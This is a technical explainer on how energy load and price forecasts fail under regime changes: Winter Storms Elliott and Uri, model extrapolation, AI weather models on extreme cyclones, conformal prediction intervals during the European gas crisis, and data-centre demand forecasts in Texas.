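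Forecasting may have mattered more at Duke. According to ScottMadden's consultancy report *Winter Storm Elliott*, the demand forecast for Duke Energy Carolinas was around 10% too low. On a load of 20 GW, roughly that utility's size, the error would be 2 GW, about as much as both Duke utilities cut. But an accurate forecast might not have prevented the cuts, because Duke would still have needed plants or imports to meet the extra demand.

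The comparison between operators suggests that power station failures also contributed to the disconnections. The Southwest Power Pool had a larger percentage forecast error than TVA but disconnected no customers. Across the eastern grid, 90,500 MW of generation failed, did not start or ran at reduced output because of problems during the storm. NERC's chief executive called the loss of generation from freezing and fuel problems unprecedented (NERC, 2023). Nearly 80% of the failures that owners attributed to freezing happened at temperatures above the plant's documented minimum, so owners had also overestimated how much cold their equipment could withstand.

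An accurate forecast might have prevented some of the plant failures, but PJM does not estimate how many. If PJM had forecast 136 GW, it might have told more gas plants to run a day earlier. Their owners would have had more time to buy fuel before a long weekend, when few people trade gas, and more plants would have been warm when the cold arrived. Of the units in PJM that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5% suffered a forced outage, although some of these may have been older and less reliable.

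### Winter Storm Uri

Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021, is often cited as a forecasting failure. Zhao and colleagues include it in their list, and a former chairman of FERC told S&P Global that demand in both Uri and Elliott had been far greater than forecast. For Uri, this is true of the seasonal forecast. ERCOT's most extreme scenario for the winter of 2020–21 had a peak of 67.2 GW, but ERCOT later estimated that demand would have reached 76.8 GW if it had not disconnected anyone. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (University of Texas at Austin, 2021) puts the gap at about 9.6 GW, or 14% of the scenario.

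But ERCOT had to cut as much as 20 GW, about twice that gap, while more than 50 GW of its generating capacity was unavailable. Gas production in Texas also fell by 70% compared with January, according to FERC and NERC. On the worst day, ERCOT needed every plant that could run, so a more accurate day-ahead forecast would have changed very little. A better seasonal forecast could have done more, because ERCOT would have had months to postpone maintenance and press owners to protect their plants against frost, though it might not have done either.

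The blackouts also make it hard to measure the day-ahead error. Once an operator disconnects customers, the meters show how much power it could supply, not how much people wanted. Suppose the forecast is 75 GW, demand is 77 GW and the operator cuts 20 GW. Metered load is then 57 GW, and a forecast that was 2 GW too low appears to be 18 GW too high.

Blackouts can also harm later forecasts, because meters don't record the demand of disconnected customers. A model fitted to the metered load would predict that Texans use less electricity in extreme cold, so the forecaster has to add the missing load back or leave those days out. PJM made this kind of correction for Elliott when it added back the load that customers had cut at its request. The correction is much less certain after a large blackout, because nobody knows exactly how much electricity the disconnected customers would have used.

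### How different models extrapolate

A model's forecast for a day colder than any in its training data depends mostly on the type of model, because no data constrain it there. On the invented grid, load rises by 1 GW for each degree the temperature falls, down to −5 °C, the coldest temperature in the training data. Below that, load rises by 2 GW per degree because of backup heaters.

A linear regression extends the same straight line beyond its training data, so at −15 °C it forecasts 70 GW, which would be exactly right if there were no backup heaters. Adding squared or cubed temperature terms lets a regression follow curves within the range of the data, but outside that range a small error in the curvature causes a forecast error that grows quickly.

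A decision tree divides the training days into groups and forecasts the average load of the group that a new day falls into. Any day colder than −5 °C joins the coldest group. If that group covers −5 °C to −4 °C, its average load is about 59.5 GW, so the tree forecasts that load for both −6 °C and −15 °C. Combining hundreds of trees doesn't help, because each tree's forecast is constant beyond its last dividing line. A method that copies load from the most similar past day has the same problem, and PJM's slides list a similar-day method among its models.

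The most common neural networks use ReLU units, which each output either zero or a rising straight line. Far enough from the training data, the forecast of such a network also follows a straight line, but the slope depends on the few training days near the edge. With a slope of 0.8 GW per degree instead of 1, the forecast at −15 °C is 68 GW. Other networks use units whose output has an upper and lower limit, so their forecasts level off. The table uses one that levels off 3 GW above the highest load in training, with a forecast of 60 + 3 × tanh(x/3) GW at x degrees below −5 °C.

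| Model | −5 °C | −10 °C | −15 °C | Shortfall at −15 °C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual load | 60 GW | 70 GW | 80 GW | – |
| Linear regression | 60 GW | 65 GW | 70 GW | 10 GW |
| Network with ReLU units | 60 GW | 64 GW | 68 GW | 12 GW |
| Network that levels off | 60 GW | 62.8 GW | 63.0 GW | 17.0 GW |
| Tree ensemble | 59.5 GW | 59.5 GW | 59.5 GW | 20.5 GW |

All four models do well at −5 °C, so a test on ordinary winters would barely distinguish them. Without the backup heaters, actual load at −15 °C would be 70 GW, and the tree-based models would still be 10.5 GW too low. They underestimate load in record cold even if load rises linearly as temperature falls.

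Averaging the models gives 65.1 GW, which is worse than the regression alone. An average helps when errors partly cancel, as with the Saturday forecast in France, but here all the errors have the same sign. Weights based on recent accuracy don't solve this, because that accuracy is measured in ordinary weather.

A forecaster who wants to keep the trees can fit a regression on temperature first and use the trees only for what it leaves unexplained. In the example, this brings the forecast at −15 °C back to about 70 GW. The remaining 10 GW comes from the backup heaters, which no model can learn about from milder days. The forecaster would need data from an earlier cold spell, a colder region or a survey of the heating systems people have installed.

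### Cyclones withheld from a weather model

The grid example is invented, and a real storm changes many things at once. Weather forecasting offers a more controlled experiment. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural network that learns to predict the weather from past weather instead of solving physical equations. They then tested whether it could still forecast those cyclones.

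The researchers trained one version of the model on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without Category 3 to 5 cyclones, the three strongest of five categories. For other versions, they left out these cyclones only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They tested every version on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

All versions were about equally accurate for global weather. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. The versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did better, with some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they applied what they had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere.

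This is stronger evidence than a case such as Elliott, because the versions differed only in their training data, but it covers only one model and one kind of weather. The researchers expect similar results for other AI weather models, which learn in much the same way, but they did not test them. The result across oceans suggests that load forecasters for a grid with no record of extreme cold could use data from a grid that has one, somewhat as Obst and colleagues used the effect of Italy's lockdown. This approach is less certain to work for electricity demand than for cyclones, because heating equipment differs between regions, while the physics of cyclones is the same everywhere.

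Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the main physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For record heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast horizons. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. The equations in a physics-based model still apply in record weather, although such a model also makes mistakes in extreme storms.

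If a grid operator feeds an AI weather model's forecasts into a load model, the two models' errors can add up. Suppose the temperature on the invented grid falls to −15 °C but the weather model forecasts −12 °C. The linear regression then forecasts 67 GW instead of 70 GW, so it underestimates load by 13 GW instead of 10 GW. Both errors make the load forecast too low, which is most likely to happen on a record cold night.

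### Learning from a few extreme days

Some researchers try to make better use of the few extreme days that a data set does contain. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, developed a neural network called AdaCNP for this purpose. It compares the conditions being forecast with a set of past examples and gives each a score for similarity. It then turns the scores into weights:

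weight of example i = e^(sᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(sⱼ/τ)

Here s is the score, and τ, the temperature setting, controls how selective the weights are. Suppose one cold day scores 2 and two mild days score 0. A plain average gives each day a weight of 33%. With τ = 1 the cold day gets 79%, and with τ = 0.5 it gets 96%. The network combines the weighted examples with the conditions being forecast and outputs a mean and a variance for load. It learns the scoring in advance, so an operator wouldn't have to retrain it when a storm approaches.

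On real load data from extreme periods, Hu and colleagues report a mean squared error 22% lower than that of the best alternative they tried. The root mean squared error, which measures the typical error in GW, is therefore about 12% lower. This reduction would be useful, but much smaller than the increase in PJM's error during Elliott.

The method also needs at least a few relevant examples. If the coldest day in the history is −5 °C, that day may get nearly all the weight in a forecast for −15 °C, but the network still has to extrapolate the remaining ten degrees. PJM could have given such a method more relevant examples by including the winters of 2014 and 2018.

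### PJM's changes and later winters

PJM's report contains 30 recommendations. One is to review the forecasting of extreme weather with outside experts. Another is to work out when PJM should hold more operating reserve because of extreme temperatures, rapid temperature changes or an uncertain load forecast. Both were still under review or pending when PJM published the report in July 2023. The utility Kentucky Power filed a copy of the report with its state regulator. Kentucky Power's load during the storm was 46% above its average monthly peak over the previous year.

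On 19 May 2023, PJM raised its reserve requirement to 1.3 times the largest single loss of supply it plans for, because reserves had responded poorly when called on. The extra capacity also gives some protection against a forecast that is too low.

The next severe cold spell came in January 2024. PJM said its load forecasts were consistently within 3% of the actual peak, according to PA Environment Daily (2024), a news site. Forced outages reached about 16 GW, compared with 46 GW in Elliott. These figures don't show how much the changes to forecasting contributed to the improvement, because the models' training data could by then include Elliott and the January cold didn't coincide with Christmas.

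In January 2025, PJM's load reached a new winter record of about 143.7 GW, and no operator in the eastern United States had to order blackouts. As in Elliott, the absence of blackouts is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because enough working power stations can make up for a large forecast error.

A three-year training window also limits how long data from a storm can improve a model. If PJM still moves its window forward in the same way, it trained its models for the winter of 2025–26 on data from mid-2022 to mid-2025, which includes Elliott. The models for the winter of 2026–27 would then be the first since the storm to be trained without it, unless PJM's staff choose to keep those days.

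## The European energy price crisis and prediction intervals

The European energy price crisis began in mid-2021 and lasted more than a year, whereas Winter Storm Elliott was over within days. Natural gas had cost around €20 per MWh for most of the previous decade, but in August 2022 it briefly cost more than €300. Prices also moved much more from day to day. Schlueter, Pappert and Neumann (2024), in *Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks*, measured this using month-ahead contracts on the Dutch TTF, Europe's main gas trading hub. The standard deviation of the daily price change rose from €0.45 per MWh before July 2021 to €11.54 between then and January 2023.

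Europe had more gas than it needed until mid-2021. Then the Russian company Gazprom cut its deliveries in the run-up to the war in Ukraine, and the market calmed only in the warm winter of 2022–23. Electricity prices followed gas prices because the most expensive power station needed in a given hour largely sets the electricity price, and that station often burns gas. In France, electricity for next-day delivery cost about €40 per MWh on average in 2019. From around October 2021, its price rose steeply and became much more volatile, along with the prices of gas and carbon permits.

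Unlike the level shift in a lockdown, a rise in volatility may increase only the spread of the errors. The forecast can then still be right on average, but it will underestimate how far off it might be.

### Why traders and operators need a range

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. Suppose a gas plant's fuel and carbon permits cost €80 per MWh, and tomorrow's forecast price is €90. With a 90% interval of €85 to €95, running the plant is almost certainly profitable. If the interval is €40 to €140, the owner could easily lose money on every MWh and may prefer to sell some output in advance at a fixed price.

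Traders use prediction intervals to decide how much to buy and how much cash to hold against losses. Grid operators buy reserve capacity and electricity to replace what is lost in their lines, so they need to know how high the bill could go. O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025) report in *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* that better intervals raised simulated trading returns in the day-ahead market and in the balancing market, which corrects mismatches between supply and demand close to delivery.

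Coverage alone is a poor measure of the quality of prediction intervals. A forecaster could reach exactly 90% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth. Good intervals have the right coverage and are as narrow as possible.

### Gas-price intervals during and after the shock

Schlueter and colleagues tested seven ways of producing 90% intervals for the next day's gas price, with 3,123 daily prices from September 2010 to January 2023. The simplest was ARMA-APARCH, a statistical model that forecasts the price from recent prices and the spread of its errors from recent errors:

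spread tomorrow = c₀ + c₁ × spread today + c₂ × |today's error|

Suppose, for illustration, that the model sets the next day's spread to 0.027 plus 0.85 times today's spread plus 0.12 times the size of today's error. A €10 error then raises a spread of €0.50 to about €1.65 the next day, without any refitting. The second statistical model was a copula, which describes the strength of the dependence between consecutive prices separately from the distribution of the prices.

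The other five were neural networks of three types: a plain one (MLP), a convolutional one (TCN) and an LSTM, which keeps an internal memory of earlier inputs. The researchers trained them with two loss functions. The pinball loss treats each end of the interval as a separate forecast. For the upper end, the loss is 0.95 for every euro the price is above the forecast and 0.05 for every euro it is below, so the average loss is lowest at a level that prices exceed 5% of the time. The "quality-driven" loss instead increases with the interval's width and adds a penalty if coverage drops below 90%. The researchers refitted the networks every ten days.

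The results were as follows, with widths in euros per MWh:

| Model | Coverage, June 2021 to January 2022 | Width | Coverage, October 2022 to January 2023 | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARMA-APARCH | 83.6% | 14.8 | 88.3% | 27.1 |
| Copula | 58.2% | 10.7 | 83.3% | 25.1 |
| MLP, pinball | 83.6% | 19.1 | 88.5% | 31.4 |
| MLP, quality-driven | 90.7% | 22.1 | 97.8% | 61.6 |
| TCN, pinball | 63.0% | 11.6 | 89.5% | 35.0 |
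| TCN, quality-driven | 88.2% | 27.8 | 85.8% | 37.6 |
| LSTM, pinball | 27.4% | 15.8 | 89.5% | 36.2 |

In the first period, six of the seven models had intervals that covered less than 90% of prices, though the 88.2% could be due to chance in a sample of 165 days. The LSTM did worst by far. On days when the price fell outside its interval, it missed by about €17 on average, compared with less than €4 for ARMA-APARCH, and almost all of its penalty came from prices above the upper end. When the researchers inserted a rough copy of the 2022 price peak into its training data, the LSTM performed about as well as the other networks. This test uses future information, so it isn't a fair forecast, but it suggests that the LSTM failed mainly because its original training data contained no such prices.

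The two best models during the shock were the plain network with the quality-driven loss, which had the best coverage, and ARMA-APARCH, which had the best interval score (27.0, against 30.3 for the network). For a 90% interval, this score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the price falls outside the interval. The choice between the two models therefore depends on how much a price outside the interval costs the user.

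For the second period, Schlueter and colleagues conclude that the models overestimated volatility because they had learned from the crisis. The intervals were wider, in most cases by a factor of 1.6 to 3. But intervals that were too wide overall would have contained more than 90% of prices, and only one model's did. Its intervals were €61.60 wide and contained 97.8% of prices. The other models' intervals may have been too wide on quiet days and too narrow on volatile ones, which a 60-day average would hide.

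The study also leaves out the worst of the crisis. Its tables cover the two periods above, and the invasion of Ukraine and the price peak of summer 2022 fell between them. The text dates the shock to 2021 in some places and to the period from summer 2022 in others.

### Conformal prediction and its slow recovery

Conformal prediction turns any model's forecasts into intervals, using the model's past errors. The forecaster fits the model on one part of the data, uses it to forecast another part, called the calibration set, and records the size of each error. With 99 errors, the 90% interval extends above and below the next forecast by the 90th smallest error. If the next error behaves like the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the price has a 90% chance of falling inside the interval.

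If the model already produces intervals, the forecaster can correct those instead. The recorded error is then how far the price fell outside the interval, or a negative number if it fell inside. If the 90th smallest of these errors is €5, an interval of €60 to €80 becomes €55 to €85.

The method works with any model, though a bad model gets wide intervals. It doesn't require normally distributed errors, but it assumes they are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This assumption is false after a break, when all the large errors come at the end.

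Suppose a market's forecast errors have a standard deviation of €2 in calm times and €20 in a crisis, and the forecaster always calibrates on the last 500 days. The correct interval is the forecast plus or minus €3.30 in calm times and €32.90 in the crisis. As crisis days gradually replace calm ones in the calibration set, the intervals widen:

| Days since the crisis began | Half-width of the interval | Coverage in the crisis |
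| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | €3.30 | 13% |
| 50 | €4.60 | 18% |
| 100 | €13.50 | 50% |
| 250 | €25.60 | 80% |
| 500 | €32.90 | 90% |

If the crisis ends after 250 days, the half-width stays at €25.60 for the next 250 days, nearly eight times what calm conditions require, because the window first drops the calm days from before the crisis. The intervals take about 450 days after the crisis ends to return to nearly their normal width. Crisis data can similarly harm a model that forecasters retrain on a moving window. With a shorter window, the intervals would recover sooner, but the estimate of how large the rare errors are would be less reliable. Choosing a window for point forecasts involves a similar trade-off.

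### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to react faster. Their method, often shortened to ACI, leaves the target alone but changes the miss rate used to calculate the interval:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (a − miss(t))

Here a is the target miss rate, a(t) the working rate for day t, and g the step size. Miss(t) is 1 if the price fell outside the interval and 0 if inside. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, one miss lowers the working rate from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055. The next interval is then wider, because it is set to cover 94.5% of the calibration set instead of 90%. Each hit raises the rate by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

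Whatever the data, the share of misses over T days satisfies

|share of misses − a| ≤ (max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (g × T)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the share of misses approaches the target in the long run. The result doesn't require exchangeability and holds through any number of breaks. With the values above, the right-hand side is 19/T. After a year this is about 0.05, so the share of misses can't be above roughly 15%. For the first 21 days it is more than 0.9, so the bound doesn't rule out a miss every day.

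### The first days after a break

The limit on too many misses is actually tighter than the formula implies. Adding up the daily changes in the working rate gives

misses beyond the target = (a(1) − a(T+1)) / g

The rate can't fall below −g, because a rate below zero means an infinitely wide interval, which never misses. If the working rate is 0.1 when the break comes, the number of misses from then on can exceed one-tenth of the days by at most 0.15 / 0.05 = 3. Up to four of the first ten days can therefore be misses, including all of the first three.

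In the invented market, with 500 calm days for calibration, the crisis might begin like this:

| Day | Working rate | Half-width | Forecast error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | €3.30 | €14 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | €3.90 | €22 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | €5.50 | €17 | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Infinite | €25 | Hit |

Three misses in a row have a probability of about 58% here, because the calibration set still consists almost entirely of calm days and even a 99% interval is far too narrow. After those misses, the interval is infinite for eight days, until the working rate rises above zero again on day 12. By then the largest errors in the calibration set come from the crisis, and the half-width is just under €30, close to the €32.90 needed during the crisis. The interval adjusts much faster than with ordinary conformal prediction, which needed 250 days or more, but for the first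 eleven days the trader's interval is either too narrow or infinite.

Gibbs and Candès used a smaller step of 0.005 in their tests. This step makes infinite intervals rarer but raises the limit from 3 to 21 extra misses, so the first 23 days could all be misses. The limit also rises if intervals were too wide before the break, because a long run of hits pushes the working rate above 0.1.

They tested ACI by forecasting the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and showed results for four on which the ordinary method clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The ordinary method's coverage fell far below 90%, while ACI's stayed within the range expected from chance. But the researchers averaged coverage over 500 trading days, about two years. Ten straight misses would lower such an average by only two percentage points, so it is a poor measure of coverage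 in the first days of the crisis.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step helps after a break but makes the intervals longer than necessary in stable times. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, calculated the extra length for exchangeable errors, where ordinary conformal prediction already works. With normally distributed errors and 99% intervals, a step of 0.03 makes the intervals 1.59% longer on average, and a step of 0.05 makes them 3.38% longer.

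ACI can help even without a break if errors persist from day to day. In a simulated series where each error included 99% of the previous one, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 72.6% of 500 outcomes, even with an up-to-date calibration set. ACI covered 90% with a step size of 0.01 and 92% with a step size of 0.05.

Zaffran and colleagues also developed AgACI so that forecasters don't have to choose a step size. It runs ACI with many step sizes and takes a weighted average of the resulting intervals, giving more weight to those that have performed better. It weights the lower and upper ends separately and replaces infinite values with a fixed limit. AgACI came close to the target coverage in all their simulations, but they had not proved that it keeps ACI's long-run guarantee.

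The guarantee itself can make intervals less steady. Even perfect 90% intervals miss a varying number of times by chance. Over 400 days, they miss 40 times on average, with a standard deviation of 6. ACI with a step of 0.05 and a starting rate of 0.1 allows at most 43 misses, so it has to widen the intervals even when the extra misses are due to chance. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, proved that some of this instability is unavoidable. A method can keep the share of misses within a margin that shrinks like 1/√T on any data and still be about as accurate as ordinary conformal prediction when the data are stable. If the margin has to shrink faster, as it does in ACI with a fixed step, the method is less accurate on stable data. Their solution uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the number of misses is about to leave the permitted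 range.

Later work has tried to speed up the recovery. In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès bounded how far the working rate can be from the ideal one over shorter periods, without needing to know the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past errors using new data, but it still guarantees coverage only over the long run. Neither method can widen an interval before the first surprising price arrives.

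### French electricity prices before and during the crisis

Zaffran and colleagues, several of them at EDF, first tested these methods on French electricity prices from 2019, a calm year. An auction at noon sets the price for each hour of the following day. The researchers fitted a separate random forest for each hour, using earlier prices, the day of the week and forecast consumption, and produced 90% intervals.

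Ordinary conformal prediction covered more than 90% of prices because its calibration data contained more price spikes than 2019 did. ACI with steps of 0.01 and 0.05 had the narrowest intervals while keeping correct coverage. AgACI's intervals were slightly wider than necessary. In this calm year, adapting helped by narrowing the intervals rather than by improving coverage.

The crisis was a much harder test. Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, trained their models on data from 2016 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020 and 2021, for five hours of each day. They added gas, oil and coal prices and the announced availability of French nuclear plants to the inputs, and regularly refitted the models on a moving window.

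They reported the results separately for the periods before and after September 2021, when volatility rose and the relation between the inputs and the price shifted. Until then, the forecast of load minus renewable generation had been an important input. Afterward, fuel prices became much more important and this forecast less so.

Of the basic models, only a random forest and an additive model similar to the one EDF uses for load reached their target coverage before September 2021. From September 2021, none did. Refitting widened the intervals, but not enough.

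Adding ordinary conformal prediction didn't solve the problem in either period, and it made the random forest's coverage worse. One reason was that the standard procedure fits a model once and uses it to forecast the whole calibration set, so the model can be months out of date by the end. Dutot and colleagues refitted the model before every calibration day, so that each recorded error came from a forecast one day ahead, like the forecasts in actual use. In the period before September 2021, this change brought coverage to the target and made the intervals narrower. After that date, coverage improved considerably for a linear model, while the random forest's coverage returned to roughly its uncorrected level.

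AgACI brought coverage closer to the target after September 2021, but coverage still fell short. The best results came from applying AgACI to every model and then averaging the intervals with weights that changed daily, similar to the weighted load forecasts during the French lockdown. The method also combined models fitted on windows from 90 days to four years.

For the widest intervals, the lower end relied mostly on random forests and long training periods, while the upper end relied mostly on additive models and short training periods. Dutot and colleagues suggest that the models differed because additive models extrapolate well, while random forests combine inputs more flexibly. Low prices had changed less, so old data were still useful for predicting them.

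In October 2021 the weights became almost equal because all the models were performing about equally badly. A plain average of all the forecasts had similar coverage in this period, so the main benefit of the learned weights was narrower intervals. A company could therefore have had much of the same protection without an elaborate weighting algorithm.

Dutot and colleagues call the combined forecasts trustworthy, which seems too strong for such a short test. The crisis period had only 122 days, or 610 hourly prices, and prices on the same day tend to move together. The researchers also picked the best combination after seeing the results. The data end in December 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before corrosion problems closed many French nuclear plants in 2022.

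Later work has not filled this gap for France. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) uses French prices again, but only from 2016 to 2019. For other markets, *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites work by Jensen and colleagues on European day-ahead prices, where coverage of 80% intervals had fallen to about 74% as conditions changed. They brought it back to 80% with a controller that reacts to both the latest miss and the accumulated total. The same review cites 90% intervals for Singapore with coverage between 90.5% and 99.1%, depending on the season. These intervals did not miss too often, but in some seasons they were probably much wider than necessary.

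### Predicting returns in Singapore

A more optimistic result also comes from Singapore, which imports most of its gas and so was also affected by the crisis. Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, compared 15 models and four ways of combining them, using 619 inputs and daily data from 2003 to 2023. They report that one combination, which penalises models for making similar predictions, predicted well both before and after the 2021 energy crisis.

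But they predicted returns, the change in the logarithm of the price, instead of the price itself. Like differencing, this turns a lasting jump in the price, say from $50 to $200, into a single outlier. However, an error of 10 percentage points in the return is an error of about $5 at the old price and $20 at the new one, which costs a generator or trader four times as much.

Their accuracy measure also hides this. It is one minus the ratio of the model's squared errors to those of a simple benchmark, such as one based on the previous value. The three best individual models scored around 37% against that benchmark. If a crisis doubles the errors of both the model and the benchmark, the score stays the same, but intervals based on the old errors are half as wide as they should be.

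Cai and colleagues found that returns were more predictable when the market was volatile, and that their predictability shifted around the start of the energy crisis and again around the invasion of Ukraine. When they tested for breaks in how much each input mattered, the most common date was September 2021, the same month fuel prices began to dominate the French models.

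## Data centre demand in Texas

Forecasters get much more warning of new data centres than they did of lockdowns, storms and price crises, because a developer has to ask a utility for a grid connection long before the site draws power. In Texas, the requests now add up to several times the present demand. But few of the sites are running yet, so past load is of little use in predicting the regime change they may bring, and forecasters have to judge how many of the requests will lead to operating sites.

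In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) filed a preliminary long-term forecast with the Public Utility Commission of Texas, projecting peak demand of 367,790 MW in 2032, more than four times the record of 85,508 MW set in August 2023. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said in the same announcement that he believed the figure "to be higher than expected future load growth".

### An economic forecast plus a list of projects

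The forecast has two parts. An econometric base projects ordinary demand from the expected growth of the economy. To this ERCOT adds the projects that utilities report: medium loads of 25 to 75 MW and large loads of 75 MW or more, including data centres, cryptocurrency mines and factories. The yearly figures in ERCOT's *CEO Update* (2026) show how much each part contributes:

| Year | Base | Base plus reported projects | Projects' share |
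| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 98.1 GW | 112.4 GW | 13% |
| 2029 | 105.4 GW | 278.0 GW | 62% |
| 2032 | 111.3 GW | 367.8 GW | 70% |

The base grows by 13% in six years, while the reported projects grow eighteenfold.

The first year, 2026, already allows a rough check of ERCOT's long-term forecast, which was 23% above the highest load by late July, 91,308 MW (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). The forecast also exceeded the roughly 104,850 MW of generating capacity that ERCOT (2026) expected to have for the summer, so taken literally it implied a shortage. Cooler weather than the forecast assumed may explain part of the gap. But in June, ERCOT's separate summer forecast was for a peak of about 92,200 MW, 1% above the July figure (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Texas grid operators project confidence despite expectation to break energy demand records*).

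### From requested megawatts to load

Past data are of little help because so little of the load in the queue of connection requests is operating yet. In its April newsletter, ERCOT (2026) counted about 446 GW of requests. Of this, 321 GW had no studies submitted, 93.7 GW was under review, 22 GW had met ERCOT's planning requirements, and 3.2 GW had permission to switch on but wasn't operating. Only 5.9 GW, or 1.3% of the total, was in use.

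Some connection requests are speculative, and others are duplicates from developers who apply at several sites but intend to build at one. An Ohio utility with more than 30 GW of prospective data centre demand began asking for firmer financial commitments. About 13 GW went on to engineering studies and 5.6 GW, less than a fifth of the original figure, ended in binding contracts, according to *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026), a press release from EPSA, the trade association of competitive power producers. Part of the drop may reflect projects that moved elsewhere or put off signing.

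A forecaster can discount a list of requests in three steps:

expected load = requested MW × chance of being built × share online by the target year × share of capacity used at the peak

Suppose developers request 100 GW, with 20 GW due each year from 2028 to 2032. The forecaster expects 40% of it to be built, one year late, and to use half its capacity when demand on the whole system peaks.

| Step | Assumption | Left in 2032 |
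| --- | --- | --- |
| Requested | 20 GW a year for five years | 100 GW |
| Built | 40% | 40 GW |
| Online by 2032 | One year late, so 80% | 32 GW |
| Used at the peak | 50% | 16 GW |

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Lower case | Higher case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being built: 20% or 60% | 8 GW | 24 GW |
| Delay: two years or none | 12 GW | 20 GW |
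| Share used: 30% or 80% | 9.6 GW | 25.6 GW |
| All three together | 3.6 GW | 48 GW |

Delay seems to matter least here only because the building programme ends in 2032. A one-year delay halves the 40 GW due in 2029.

The expected value also doesn't show that the projects tend to succeed or fail together, because they all depend on demand for AI services and on the same lenders and equipment makers. If the 100 GW consisted of 100 independent projects of 1 GW, each with a 40% chance of being built, developers would usually build between 30 and 50 GW. If instead 60% were built in a boom and 20% in a slump, and both were equally likely, the expected value would still be 40 GW, but the amount built would be near 60 GW or near 20 GW.

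Evidence on these factors is thin. EPSA cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50–60% of the US data centre capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. For Texas, the best source is *Predicting the Unpredictable* by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, a study that ERCOT carried out with the consultancy DNV. The team checked samples of listed projects and connection requests against permits, satellite images, press reports and interviews with developers, and assigned each site a likely opening date. Their central forecast for 2027 was 35.8 GW of operating capacity. The low case, which assumes delays of one to two years and some failures, was 19.4 GW, or 46% less. The cases converge by 2030 because developers will have opened or abandoned most of the sampled projects by then.

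Rosenberg and colleagues also had meter data from 54 sites, where average load was about 20% of the approved connection in the first 1,000 days and reached 30% by 2,000 days. Planners care more about the load at the system's peak, which was 3.3% of ERCOT's total in 2025, according to the study. That is roughly 2.8 GW of a peak of about 84 GW, at a time when Texas had 10.2 GW of data centres and cryptocurrency mines.

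Applying that ratio to all new sites assumes that they will behave like the old ones. Many of the old ones are cryptocurrency mines, which can switch off at peak times, or data centres still filling up with equipment. A large AI data centre may run much closer to full power. The study's model of where new data centres will go has a similar weakness, because it is based on a single year of changes.

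### The regulator's decision

Commissioners needed a forecast they could use for planning. Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman called the long-term forecast the "backbone" of the state's reliability planning, according to KRGV's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand*. In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave two ways to reduce the April forecast.

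ERCOT considered two ways to adjust the new requests. The first was to apply a historical realisation rate. ERCOT would take the data centres and similar sites that utilities had reported in 2025 as due to start by 1 March 2026, calculate the share that had started, and discount the new requests accordingly. The second was to count only projects that pass the entry tests for Batch Zero, ERCOT's first combined study of large connection requests. ERCOT recommended the second option because the Batch Zero study leads to a plan for transmission lines, and because the industry had examined its criteria more thoroughly.

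The regulator agreed on 18 June. ERCOT (2026) explains in its June newsletter that Batch Zero sorts more than 450 GW of requests into three groups. Mature projects with completed studies keep their full allocation, and the new forecast is based on them. Less advanced projects go through the study to find out how much power the grid can deliver to them, and the rest wait for a later batch. ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify for the first two groups.

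The realisation rate measures what forecasters want to know, but it comes from one set of projects over a short period and could change quickly with the fortunes of the AI industry. Batch Zero relies on conditions that ERCOT can check, such as control of the site, a binding construction contract and financial security. But a project can meet every condition and still open late or use half its allocation, which would make the forecast too high. Batch Zero also leaves out projects that apply later, which could make the forecast too low for 2032.

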